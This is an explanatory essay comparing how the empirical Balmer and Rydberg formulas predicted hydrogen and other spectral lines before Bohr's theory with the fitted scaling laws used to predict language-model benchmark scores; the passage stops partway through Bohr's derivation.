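# Can a predictive rule be trusted before anyone knows why it works? The Rydberg formula and the rules used to predict language-model behaviour

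## What does it mean to trust a rule without knowing why it works?

An unexplained rule, or empirical regularity, is a formula or correlation that predicts observations although nobody knows why it works. A famous example from late nineteenth-century physics concerns the light of hydrogen. Hydrogen gas glows when an electric current runs through it, and a prism separates the glow into a few sharp lines of colour. The Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer in 1885, and the Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg a few years later, found formulas that give the wavelengths of such lines from whole numbers. Neither man could say what in the atom made the formulas work, and no theory explained it until Niels Bohr's in 1913.

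Companies that build AI language models now rely on similar rules. During training, developers record how badly a model predicts text, and they fit a curve that converts this error into an expected score on a test of, say, science questions. Using the results of earlier models, they can estimate the score of a model they have not yet built without explaining what goes on inside it.

### Lines, losses and fitted curves

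A spectral line is a single wavelength of light that an element emits or absorbs. Hydrogen's red line has a wavelength of about 656 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Spectroscopists often give a line's wavenumber instead, which is the number of waves per centimetre, or one divided by the wavelength in centimetres. For the red line it is about 15,200. An element's lines fall into series, families of lines that one formula generates as a whole number in it increases. Balmer's formula gives hydrogen's red line when that number is 3 and the next line, which is blue-green, when it is 4.

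A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that actually come next in an enormous body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over many pieces. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39, and one that always gave it a probability of one in two would have a loss of about 0.69.

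Most people care less about a model's loss than about its downstream performance, which is how well it does tasks such as answering medical questions or repairing software. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, training data or computing power. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes downstream scaling laws as attempts to predict task performance at larger scales from pretraining losses at smaller ones.

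*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the usual method as having two stages. The first uses a curve to predict a surrogate measure from the training budget. A surrogate is a quantity that is easier or faster to observe than the outcome that matters, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to correct answers. The second stage uses another curve to predict benchmark accuracy from the surrogate. When the surrogate is loss, researchers often make this second curve S-shaped, so that it is flat near the level of guessing for weak models, then rises, then flattens near a ceiling. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions that researchers make before they fit such a curve. They assume that the average loss contains everything they need to know about the model to predict its score on every task,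 and that the relation between loss and score is S-shaped.

Fitting a curve means choosing its free parameters so that it passes as near as possible to the data. A free parameter is a number in the formula that is set only by this fitting. An S-shaped curve can have four: its floor, its ceiling, its steepness, and the loss at which it is halfway between floor and ceiling. (A language model's internal numbers, often billions of them, are also called parameters, but they are different from the few in a fitted curve.) A common method, least squares, picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. Researchers then check the result with goodness-of-fit statistics, as the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports. These measure how small the remaining gaps are.

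Using a fitted curve to predict values inside the range of the data is interpolation, and using it outside that range is extrapolation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million for validation, and held back a model size of 268 million for the final test. A prediction for a model with 20 million parameters would have been interpolation, but the final test required extrapolation to about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit.

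### What counts as a mechanism

"Knowing why" a rule works usually means knowing the mechanism behind it. Philosophers have defined "mechanism" in many ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal, widely supported definition: a mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for a phenomenon. Its example is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and certain other gases absorb infrared, so heat enters more easily than it leaves.

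A mechanism, in the sense that matters for predictive rules, is the parts of a system and their interactions that produce a regularity and determine when it holds. Someone who knows only that warm periods and high carbon dioxide tend to go together has an unexplained rule. Knowing the parts would also let them work out what would happen if one changed. For example, a gas that let infrared through would trap no heat, however much of it there was. The philosopher James Woodward's definition, which the encyclopedia quotes, requires a model of a mechanism to show how the output would vary if the inputs or the components did. This requirement matters most for trusting a rule, because a rule fails when something it depends on changes.

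Knowledge of why a rule works comes in degrees. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, use the example of the finding that lower blood pressure prevents strokes. A simple mechanism is that vessels under less pressure tear less often. One can then ask how tearing works in cells, then in molecules, and so on down to laws of physics that nobody can explain further. A doctor who wants to prevent strokes does not need most of these explanations.

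The AI rules are partly explained too. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive part of the pattern in how loss falls, for the case where training data is the limiting factor. They use measured properties of language and no free parameters. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nobody yet knows why loss falls so regularly as models grow. So "unexplained" has to mean something like "without an explanation good enough to show where the rule stops holding", and that will be truer of some rules than of others.

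### Fit, new cases and action

People who say a rule works may mean that it fits the existing data, that it will hold in cases nobody has examined, or that it is safe to act on. These claims need different evidence, and people can easily offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

Of the reasons to trust a rule, a good fit to existing data is the easiest to obtain. For any ten points on a chart, no two directly above one another, a polynomial with ten free parameters can pass exactly through all of them, whatever produced them, but it may swing wildly between and beyond them. A curve with two free parameters that comes close to the same ten points is more impressive, because two parameters are too few to fit most sets of ten points closely. Even then, other curves may fit the points equally well but give different predictions beyond them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*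 (2026) raises this worry about scaling laws, whose mathematical form may be an artefact of fits that were too tightly constrained.

Whether a rule will hold in new cases depends heavily on what "new" means. *Predict before you train* (2026) relates the pretraining loss of particle-physics models to their background rejection, the ability to screen out events that physicists are not looking for. The evidence comes from held-out samples, which are data set aside from training. The paper cautions that this does not show that loss alone predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

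The US standards agency NIST draws a similar distinction in its 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a wider population of similar questions. A rule that holds for new questions of the same kind could still fail on a different kind of task or on a customer's actual work, so saying that a rule "generalises" is not very informative without naming the tasks it generalises to.

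Deciding whether to act on a rule requires judging how bad a mistake would be, which no amount of data can show. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared two hypotheses: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. No evidence can make either certain, but we rightly demand far more evidence for the drug because a mistake would be so much worse. A one-in-fifty chance of error would be tolerable for buckles but unacceptable for a medicine. Rudner concluded that anyone who accepts a hypothesis, including a scientist, makes a value judgement.

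In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, then accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. Scientists should supply probabilities and leave the stakes to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He held that announcing that a probability is 90% already means accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%. They disagree about who makes the value judgement, but on both views a probability alone cannot determine what anyone should do.

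The same curve can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. If a developer uses it to choose between two training methods, a wrong prediction may waste some computing time. Using a predicted score to justify skipping a safety test requires the curve to be much more reliable, and a closer fit to past data does not show that it is.

### Rules before reasons

One intuition is that unexplained rules are normal and that refusing to use them would have severely held back science. Simon and colleagues list physical laws that began as unexplained regularities and were explained later, including Kepler's for the planets, Boyle's for gases and Ohm's for electric currents. Engineering has a similar history. Steam engines helped prompt the theory of heat, and people built aeroplanes largely by trial and error before aerodynamic theory was much help.

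The cases with the most at stake come from medicine. John Snow traced cholera in nineteenth-century London to a water pump on Broad Street, and the authorities disabled the pump before there was a germ theory to explain the link. In Vienna, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that women died of infection after childbirth far more often in a clinic staffed by medical students, who came to the ward from dissecting corpses, than in one staffed by midwives. When the students moved to the other clinic, the higher death rate moved with them. He had them disinfect their hands, and deaths fell sharply. Buis and van Roosmalen, who describe both cases, write that most leading obstetricians took another fifty years to accept his findings, and that many people died as a result.

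If two groups are alike in every relevant way except that one receives a treatment, a difference in outcome (chance aside) shows that the treatment did something, whether or not anyone can say how. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill pointed out in 1965 that demanding a plausible mechanism favours whatever the science of the day understands. He granted that all scientific work is incomplete, but denied that this gives anyone the freedom "to postpone the action that it appears to demand" (quoted in Rosner 2015).

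Still, Snow and Semmelweis had more evidence than a curve fitted to past data. Semmelweis changed one thing and watched what happened. His example supports acting without knowing the mechanism when such a trial is possible, but it is less clear what it supports when a trial isn't possible.

### Where does the rule stop?

The opposite intuition is that if we don't know why a rule works, we don't know where it stops working. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in his *System of Logic* (1843). If nine out of ten observed As are B, then assuming that the next A is B carries a one in ten chance of error, but only within the time, place and circumstances of the observations. We can't apply that figure to a variety of A that the count left out.

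Mill's reason was that a regularity may depend both on the laws by which causes act and on how those causes happen to be combined. On Earth, for example, coal lies on certain kinds of rock. We can't infer that any coal on another planet would do the same, because the conditions that laid down the layers in that order here need not have occurred there. Until a rule is explained, nobody knows which combination of causes it depends on, so nobody can tell whether that combination is present in a new case.

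In Open Forum's *Will bigger always mean better?*, the applied mathematician Nathan Garland contrasts engineers' rules of thumb with scaling rules derived from theory. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge relied on a rule of thumb when they scaled up proportions that had worked on smaller bridges. In 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a moderate wind set off a kind of oscillation they had not expected, and the deck broke apart. By contrast, the scaling rules that let engineers test a small model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel follow from a mathematical theorem, which engineers use to work out which quantities must match between the model and the real aircraft. Garland groups the scaling laws of language models with the rules of thumb, since they are lines fitted to data that have been very useful so far but come with no guarantee.

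Explained rules have limits too. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, every branch of physics breaks down somewhere. But they add that physicists teach those limits together with the theory, so that people can use it reliably. Someone using an unexplained rule has no such list and has to find the limits by trial and error.

The two camps may largely agree about interpolation. Mill was content to use an empirical law within its observed limits, and no admirer of Snow thinks the Broad Street pump settled how other diseases spread. They disagree about extrapolation, where predictions are most useful. Developers want to predict the score of their next model, which will be larger than any on the chart, before they spend the money to build it. They have no mechanism to consult for that model, but they do have a record of past predictions and can sometimes test the rule under deliberately varied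 conditions. The difficulty is to say how far such evidence can substitute for knowing the mechanism.

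## How did the Balmer and Rydberg formulas predict spectral lines without a theory?

For 28 years, the only reason to believe the hydrogen formula was that it worked. Balmer specialised in geometry, taught at a girls' secondary school in Basel and was about sixty when he published it. His friend Eduard Hagenbach, a colleague at the University of Basel, had interested him in spectra, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008).

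Many earlier investigators had expected the frequencies of spectral lines to be exact multiples of a lowest frequency, like those of a plucked string. In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney found that three of hydrogen's four visible lines fitted this pattern. Their wavelengths, about 6562, 4860 and 4101 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), are in inverse proportion to 20, 27 and 32, so their frequencies could be the 20th, 27th and 32nd multiples of one lowest frequency. But the remaining line, at 4340 ångströms, would have to be multiple number 30.24, and the pattern allows only whole numbers. Rydberg, in *Recherches sur la constitution des spectres d'émission des éléments chimiques* (1890), still gave Stoney part of the credit for Balmer's discovery, and Balmer's formula does reproduce Stoney's three ratios exactly.

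### Balmer's four lines

Balmer looked for a single length that would give all four wavelengths when multiplied by simple fractions. Using the measurements of the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström, he settled on 3645.6 ångströms, and the fractions were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. They don't look like a sequence until one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. Then the numerators are 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. So

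wavelength = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4),

where m is 3 for the red line and goes up by one for each line after it. For the red line this gives 3645.6 × 9/5 = 6562.08 ångströms, and Ångström had measured 6562.10. The worst of the four errors was 0.1 ångströms, about 1 part in 40,000, which Balmer thought was very likely within the error of measurement.

That is a very close fit for a formula with one free parameter, the constant 3645.6. But Balmer had also found the form of the formula gradually, by trial, and four lines are not many to match when any arithmetic is allowed.

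Balmer then calculated the line for m = 7, which came out at 3969.65 ångströms, on the edge of the visible range. He had never heard of such a line. He thought that either hydrogen rarely reached the right temperature to emit it or the formula did not hold generally. Hagenbach told him that observers had already measured it, along with several more in the ultraviolet, some of them in the light of white stars. The table gives all the wavelengths in ångströms. Ångström measured the first four lines, Hermann Vogel the fifth and William Huggins the rest.

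| m | Formula | Measured | Measured minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | −0.65 |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887.5 | −1.14 |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | −2.5 |
| 11 | 3770.24 | 3767.5 | −2.7 |

The measured wavelengths of the new lines are all slightly shorter than the formula predicts, and the last two differ the most. Balmer attributed this to differences between observers, who rarely agreed exactly. This was reasonable, since two of them had placed the red line 3.5 ångströms apart, which is more than any gap in the table. But the gaps could also have meant that the formula was starting to become less accurate further along the series. Balmer acknowledged this possibility when he listed wavelengths up to m = 17 and wrote that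 only observation could determine whether the formula held that far or whether other numerical relations gradually replaced it.

Later investigators found that Balmer's formula, with a slightly altered constant, represented the whole series. Brackett (1922) mentions in *Visible and Infra-Red Radiation of Hydrogen* that the physicist R. W. Wood had photographed the series as far as its twentieth line.

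Balmer also could find no relation between his formula and hydrogen's second, much more crowded spectrum, which is now known to come from its molecules. He did not know whether the formula applied to any other element. He thought it might be a special case of something more general, but he expected great difficulty in finding the equivalent of 3645.6 for, say, oxygen or carbon, and thought guessing would be useless without very exact measurements.

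Balmer tried one generalisation within hydrogen. He replaced the 4 in his formula, which is 2², with n² and asked what would happen if n were 3 or 4. No known lines matched, and he supposed that such lines would appear only under entirely new conditions of temperature and pressure. His formula gives the wrong wavelengths for the further hydrogen series that physicists later found, so the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography is too generous in crediting him with predicting them. With 3645.6 kept fixed, n = 3 and m = 4 give a line at 8333 ångströms, but the real one is at 18,751. Setting n = 1 gives only every second line of the series he already had, whereas hydrogen has another series far in the ultraviolet.

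The number 3645.6 depends on n, because it equals 911.4 × n². Since n was 2 in every line Balmer had, his data fitted the right generalisation and the wrong one equally well.

### Rydberg's shifted curves

Rydberg, a lecturer at Lund, wanted a formula for every element. He worked mostly from other people's tables and made few measurements himself. According to the historian Mike Sutton, when Lund's chair of physics fell vacant in 1897, two of the three experts who assessed Rydberg declared him unsuitable because he had made so few measurements. Rydberg called his method "purely empirical". He meant to find how the lines of a spectrum were related, so that he could calculate the rest from a limited number of them.

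It helped that he worked in wavenumbers. Many elements have lines that come in pairs, and in wavelengths the pairs seem unrelated. One pair in thallium is 1574 ångströms apart and another only 412. In wavenumbers the same two gaps are 7793 and 7781 per centimetre, which is the same number within the accuracy of the measurements. (The British chemist Walter Hartley had noticed this constancy before him, in three elements.)

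Rydberg then calculated the gap in wavenumber between each line in a series and the next. The gaps shrank steadily along every series. When he plotted them for lithium, sodium, thallium, zinc and other elements, the curves appeared to have the same shape, shifted sideways by different amounts. That suggested a formula of the form n = n0 − f(m + μ). Here n is the wavenumber of a line (not Balmer's n), m is the line's number in the series, n0 is the limit that the series approaches as m grows, and μ is the sideways shift. The function f would be the same for every series of every element.

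To find f, he tried the simplest thing that had the right behaviour at both ends, a constant divided by m + μ. The errors were large, and the constant came out different for different series. The next simplest was to square the denominator:

n = n0 − N0 / (m + μ)².

Rydberg was testing this when he saw Balmer's result. In wavenumbers, Balmer's formula is n = n0 × (m² − 4)/m², or n = n0 − 4n0/m². This is Rydberg's formula with μ equal to zero and N0 equal to 4n0, so hydrogen was a special case and also the best element for measuring N0. From Ångström's four lines Rydberg got a limit of 27,430.4, which he multiplied by 4 to get N0 = 109,721.6. He then used that number for every series of every element, leaving only n0 and μ as free parameters for each series.

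### Lithium and gallium

Rydberg used lithium's strongest series as his example in *On the Structure of the Line-Spectra of the Chemical Elements*, an English summary of his work. The fitted values are n0 = 43,487.7 and μ = 0.9596. For the first line, m = 1, so m + μ is 1.9596, which squared is 3.840. Dividing 109,721.6 by this gives 28,573.1, and subtracting that from 43,487.7 leaves a wavenumber of 14,914.6, or a wavelength of 6704.8 ångströms. The measured wavelength was 6705.2 ångströms.

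For the second line, the square is 8.759, which gives a wavenumber of 30,961.3 and a wavelength of 3229.8 ångströms. The measured value was 3232.0, so the formula was off by 2.2 ångströms, or about 1 part in 1,500. The other lines in the series were within about 0.8 ångströms. This is accurate enough to show which lines belong together, but much less accurate than Balmer's fit to the four visible hydrogen lines, even though the formula has two free parameters specific to lithium.

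Rydberg knew that his formula was not exact. He thought its errors were in most cases no bigger than those of the measurements, but Sutton quotes him as admitting that some deviations "greatly exceed the errors of observation". He put off looking for the exact formula because the existing measurements were not good enough to find it.

Still, the formula linked series that people had fitted separately, and a formula that merely summarised each series would have had no reason to do so. An element such as lithium or sodium has three kinds of series, which Rydberg called principal, sharp and diffuse. He found that the sharp and diffuse series of an element have the same limit. He also found that this limit could be calculated from the principal series. In the lithium example, the number subtracted for the first line was 28,573. The limits that he calculated from the lithium lines of the other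 two kinds were 28,598.5 and 28,601.1, about 0.1% away. He therefore proposed a more symmetrical formula, in which a wavenumber is the difference between two terms of the same form:

n = N0 / (m₁ + μ₁)² − N0 / (m₂ + μ₂)².

In Rydberg's formula, holding one whole number at 1 and increasing the other gives the principal series, and swapping their roles gives the sharp series. This let him calculate the spectrum of an alkali metal to a good approximation from N0 and four other constants, or three others for lithium.

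Rydberg's boldest test was on gallium. He had noticed that n0, μ and the gaps between paired lines varied regularly through the periodic table, so he thought he could estimate them for an element from its neighbours. This kind of interpolation had a bad record. Lecoq de Boisbaudran, who discovered gallium, had used a rule about line spacings to calculate the atomic weights of gallium and germanium, and his answers agreed very well with chemical analysis. But when Rydberg applied the same rule to magnesium, zinc and cadmium, a number that should have been the same for every family of elements came out as −12.22, compared with +29.76 for the family containing gallium. He concluded that Lecoq's correct answers were an accident.

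Rydberg's own test was to predict two gallium lines using only the constants of gallium's neighbours. He calculated wavelengths of 4173.7 and about 4033.7 ångströms. One set of measurements gave 4170 and 4031, and another gave 4171 and 4033. He wrote that the agreement was better than one could well expect. The gallium prediction is better evidence than the lithium fit because gallium's measured lines could not have influenced the constants, although Rydberg knew that the lines existed and chose which example to print.

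Rydberg listed ten further gallium lines that nobody had measured. He calculated two of them, at 6663.4 and 6313.5 ångströms, by putting m = 1 into the formula for the diffuse series. The Swiss physicist Walther Ritz later reported that no line had been observed in that position in any spectrum. The formula gave the spacing of the lines in a series but did not determine the value of m at which the series began.

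### A more accurate rival

The German physicists Heinrich Kayser and Carl Runge had a formula that fitted better than Rydberg's. They had measured many elements very precisely, and they wrote the wavenumber of a line as A − B/m² − C/m⁴, with three free parameters for each series. Balmer reports in *Eine neue Formel für Spektralwellen* (1897) that they had shown their formula to be more accurate even when they let Rydberg's constant vary.

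Balmer was unsatisfied with Kayser and Runge's formula. He regarded its three terms as the start of an endless series that must stand for some simpler expression, and its three constants had no demonstrable connection with one another. He looked for the simpler expression by adjusting the number that had been 4 in his hydrogen formula. His first trials on lithium missed the third line of the series, at 2741 ångströms, by 61 ångströms, then 23, then 0.8. The formula he reached was almost exactly Rydberg's, which he had not seen. Hagenbach then lent him Kayser and Runge's papers, where he read that Rydberg had published his formula years before.

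Unlike Rydberg, Balmer did not assume that all elements share one constant. He fitted it separately for each series, and most of the values were within about half a per cent of hydrogen's. This supports Rydberg's assumption as an approximation, though half a per cent is a large error in spectroscopy.

Kayser and Runge continued to maintain that their formula was more accurate, but by 1900, according to Sutton, physicists accepted Rydberg's as the more useful. Kayser and Runge's extra parameters gave a closer fit to each series, while Rydberg's shared constant and common limits let people work out one series from another.

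### Ritz's subtraction and Paschen's lines

Ritz went much further in *On a New Law of Series Spectra* (1908), where he set out what became known as the combination principle. If every wavenumber is the difference between two terms, the terms can be recombined to give new lines without any new constant. Adding or subtracting the frequencies of certain known lines therefore gives the frequencies of other lines, as *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* explains. Ritz noted that Rydberg had already suspected part of the principle.

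Balmer's hydrogen lines all have wavenumbers of the form N0/2² − N0/m². Subtracting the wavenumber of the red line (m = 3) from that of the blue-green line (m = 4) cancels the term they share and leaves N0/3² − N0/4², the wavenumber of a line in a different series. With Ångström's old measurements, the subtraction gives 20,573.0 − 15,239.0 = 5334.0 per centimetre, or a wavelength of about 18,748 ångströms, far into the infrared. Using the m = 5 line instead of the m = 4 line gives 12,817 ångströms.

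Friedrich Paschen, a German physicist who had built a sensitive instrument for measuring infrared light, looked for these lines at Ritz's suggestion. *Zur Kenntnis ultraroter Linienspektra. I* (1908) describes his many failed attempts with a glowing hydrogen tube viewed from the side. When he viewed a tube end-on, through a greater depth of gas, the line at 18,751 ångströms appeared at once. If he had stopped earlier, the missing line would have looked like a failure of the principle.

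Paschen's final values were 18,751.3 and 12,817.6 ångströms. Ritz's formula, with a newer value of N0 corrected for the effect of air on wavelengths, agrees with both to within about 1 ångström, which is within Paschen's possible error. Paschen wrote that he would not have found the second line if he had not known from the calculation where to look.

Paschen had found an infrared line in helium that belonged to none of the element's six known series, and had at first taken it for an impurity. Ritz told him that, by the combination principle, helium could have a line there. Paschen then found the next line of the same new series by searching a small region chosen by calculation. For another helium line, which had already been measured, a different combination gave a wavenumber that differed by only 0.08 from the measured value of about 26,245.

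But some of the lines the principle allowed were not observed. Ritz's combination for that last helium line also worked for potassium and rubidium, though nobody had yet seen the corresponding lines in sodium or lithium. Someone using the rule could not tell whether a missing line was too faint to see or was not emitted by the atom at all.

### Which successes were predictions?

In ordinary speech all of these results are "predictions", but they differ in how much each formula's creator knew about the lines beforehand. The table sorts the main cases by this difference. Each error is the largest gap between the calculated and measured wavelengths, as a fraction of the wavelength.

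| Lines | What people knew when the formula gave them | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, m = 3 to 6 | Balmer knew them and fitted his formula to them | 1 in 40,000 |
| Lithium, principal series | Rydberg knew them and fitted his formula to them | 1 in 1,500 |
| Gallium, two lines | Rydberg knew of them but left them out of the calculation | 1 in 1,100 |
| Hydrogen, m = 7 to 11 | Others had measured them, but Balmer did not know | 1 in 1,400 |
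| Hydrogen, two infrared lines | Nobody had observed them until Paschen looked | 1 in 13,000 |

Vogel and Huggins had already measured the ultraviolet lines that Balmer's formula predicted. The lines were still a fair test, since Balmer had not seen those measurements and could not have adjusted his formula to fit them. Because the lines were already known, they could not show that the formula could lead to new discoveries, but Paschen's lines did. Philosophers disagree about how much more weight a successful prediction deserves than an equally good fit.

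The table also shows that the formula's error depended little on how far a line was from the original data, and more on the element. Paschen's lines were in a new series, at two to three times the longest wavelength Balmer had used, yet the formula predicted them more accurately than the lithium lines that Rydberg had fitted directly. The formula was very nearly exact for hydrogen, but for other elements it was an approximation, and nobody could work out in advance how good it would be.

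In 1906 Theodore Lyman found hydrogen lines in the far ultraviolet that fit the two-term formula with its first whole number equal to 1. In 1922 Brackett added three lines to Paschen's series and found the first two lines of another series, for which that number is 4. By then physicists had Bohr's theory, so they no longer had to rely on the formula alone when searching for lines. Formulas of this kind also led to mistakes. For example, astronomers wrongly attributed lines from the star Zeta Puppis to hydrogen because they fit such a formula.

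### The vibrating atom

Rydberg believed that the lines were caused by periodic motion in atoms, and that all the series of an element came from "one system of vibrations", somewhat as a bell gives out many tones at once. The astronomer Norman Lockyer had suggested that elements break up into simpler substances, partly because the lines of sodium and potassium changed in relative strength under different conditions. Rydberg replied that the partial tones of a sounding body also vary in strength while it remains the same body.

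The picture of spectral lines as the tones of an ordinary vibrating body was wrong. A string's tones rise without limit, whereas the lines of a spectral series crowd together towards a limit. In Bohr's theory, a line comes from an atom changing from one energy to another, and the two terms in Rydberg's formula correspond to those two energies. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Robert Rydberg* (2008) points out that the terms needed a physical explanation more than the lines did, and that Rydberg, like most physicists of the time, overlooked this.

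Rydberg's mistaken picture of atomic vibrations did little harm to his calculations because they did not use it. He got N0 from hydrogen's lines and the other constants from the lines of each element, and someone with a different picture of the atom could have done the same sums. The picture did have some influence on what he looked for, because it gave him a reason to work with wavenumbers, which are proportional to frequency, and to expect the different series of an element to be related. Physicists kept both ideas after they abandoned the vibration picture.

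Ritz had a different picture of the atom, which was also wrong. He imagined an electron vibrating in the magnetic field of tiny magnets lined up inside the atom, with each term in the formula representing the influence of one magnetic pole. His principle worked just as well, so two incompatible accounts of the atom had led to the same differences between terms. The formula's success therefore could not show that either account was true.

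## Where did the formulas mislead, and what did Bohr's theory add?

On 29 October 1896 Williamina Fleming, an astronomer at the Harvard College Observatory, measured a photograph of the spectrum of Zeta Puppis, a very hot star. Besides the lines of hydrogen, she recorded six others that grew closer together towards the ultraviolet, much as hydrogen's do. Four days later the observatory's director, Edward Pickering, announced the six lines, and in *Stars having peculiar spectra* (1896) he attributed them to an element not yet found on Earth or in any other star.

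### A fit that failed at the next line

Balmer's formula did not match the six lines, so Pickering changed its constant and added another:

wavelength = 4650 × m² / (m² − 4) − 1032.

With m running from 5 to 10, the formula came within 5 ångströms of every line, and within 3 on average. Pickering was not quite satisfied, because the errors followed a pattern instead of scattering at random and were rather larger than he would expect from the measurements. He also used the formula with m = 4 to predict the next line, at 5168 ångströms, and suggested how observers might look for it.

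The real line is near 5411 ångströms. Pickering's formula was accurate to about 1 part in 1,400 for the lines he had fitted, but only to 1 part in 22 for the next line.

The table compares his formula with a simpler one, Balmer's formula with the old constant of 3645.6 but with half-integers such as 3.5 and 4.5 in place of whole numbers. All wavelengths are in ångströms. *Understanding Bohr's Helium Lines* quotes the two later measurements from the astronomer Plaskett.

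| m in Pickering's formula | Fleming's measurement | Pickering's formula | Balmer's formula with m − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none (later 5411) | 5168 | 5413 |
| 5 | 4505 (later 4541) | 4504 | 4543 |
| 6 | 4203 | 4199 | 4201 |
| 7 | 4028 | 4031 | 4027 |
| 8 | 3923 | 3928 | 3925 |
| 9 | 3857 | 3860 | 3859 |
| 10 | 3814 | 3812 | 3815 |

(Pickering printed 3858 for m = 9, but his formula gives 3860.)

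Pickering's formula was most wrong at the line measured at 4505 ångströms, because it matched that measurement almost perfectly and the measurement was off by about 36 ångströms. Pickering had described the line as very faint. His formula had two adjustable constants, which let him fit the error. Balmer's formula with half-integers has nothing to adjust, so it misses the bad measurement by 38 ångströms but comes close to the line's true position. Anyone who chose between the two formulas in 1896 by how closely they fitted all six measurements would have picked Pickering's, which failed.

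### Why hydrogen seemed right

Pickering found the better formula within months. In 1897 he published a single formula that gave hydrogen's known lines for even whole numbers and the new lines for odd ones, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Williamina Fleming and the peculiar spectrum of ζ Puppis*. This is equivalent to using half-integers in Balmer's formula. He also stopped attributing the new lines, now known as the Pickering series, to an unknown element and attributed them to hydrogen instead.

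It was a reasonable conclusion. The new lines fell between hydrogen's lines in a regular pattern and needed no constant except hydrogen's own. Rydberg had a further reason to accept it. The alkali metals have sharp, diffuse and principal series, but hydrogen seemed to have only Balmer's. Rydberg took Balmer's lines as hydrogen's diffuse series and the new ones as its sharp series. The two had the same limit, as his rules required, and from them he could calculate the missing principal series. Its first line should have the wavenumber

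n = N0 / 1.5² − N0 / 2².

With Rydberg's value of N0 from hydrogen, this is 21,334.8 per centimetre, or a wavelength of about 4687 ångströms. Merton's *On the Origin of the "4686" Series* (1915) gives Rydberg's figure as 4688 and reports that a very strong line near that wavelength did occur in nebulae and certain stars.

So Rydberg had calculated the position of a line correctly but was wrong about which element emitted it. The calculation used only wavelengths and whole or half numbers, and would have given the same result whatever gas was glowing. The correct result was therefore not evidence of which gas emitted the line, though it could easily be mistaken for support for hydrogen.

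In 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced the lines in a laboratory by sending a strong electrical discharge through tubes containing hydrogen and helium. He saw the Zeta Puppis series, a line at 4686 ångströms, and another series beginning at 3203 ångströms. He could not get them from hydrogen without helium.

That looks like good evidence for helium, but it was also consistent with hydrogen. Nobody had yet seen the lines in pure helium either, according to AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*. Helium was also known to bring out hydrogen's own lines. Merton points out that the ultraviolet lines of Balmer's series appeared in hydrogen tubes only when helium was present. Fowler attributed the lines to hydrogen because Rydberg's theoretical work seemed to justify it. But in a letter to *Nature*, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913), Bohr remarked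 that some of Fowler's lines were related to the others in a simple way yet apparently had no place in Rydberg's theory.

### Bohr's derivation

Niels Bohr, a 27-year-old Danish physicist, published his theory in July 1913. He started from Ernest Rutherford's picture of the atom, in which electrons circle a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus. Under the ordinary laws of electricity, a circling electron would radiate energy continuously and spiral inwards, so atoms would have no fixed size. In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, Bohr (1913) assumed instead that the electron can circle without radiating, but only in certain orbits, which he called stationary states. It emits light when it passes from one state to another. The light's frequency is the energy lost divided by Planck's constant, h, which physicists already used to explain the radiation of hot bodies.

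Bohr gave more than one argument for which orbits are allowed. The result is easiest to state in terms of angular momentum, which is the electron's mass times its speed times the radius of its orbit. In an allowed orbit, the angular momentum must be a whole number, τ, times h/2π. The rest follows by algebra for hydrogen, with an electron of mass mₑ and charge e moving at speed v in a circle of radius r.

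1. Electrical attraction holds the electron in its circle, so e²/r² = mₑv²/r.
2. The condition on angular momentum is mₑvr = τh/2π.
3. Eliminating v gives r = τ²h²/(4π²mₑe²), so the orbits grow as the square of τ.
4. The energy needed to pull the electron out of the atom is e²/2r, which is 2π²mₑe⁴/(τ²h²).
5. When the electron drops from state τ₁ to state τ₂, the atom loses the difference between two such energies, and dividing by h gives the frequency of the light:

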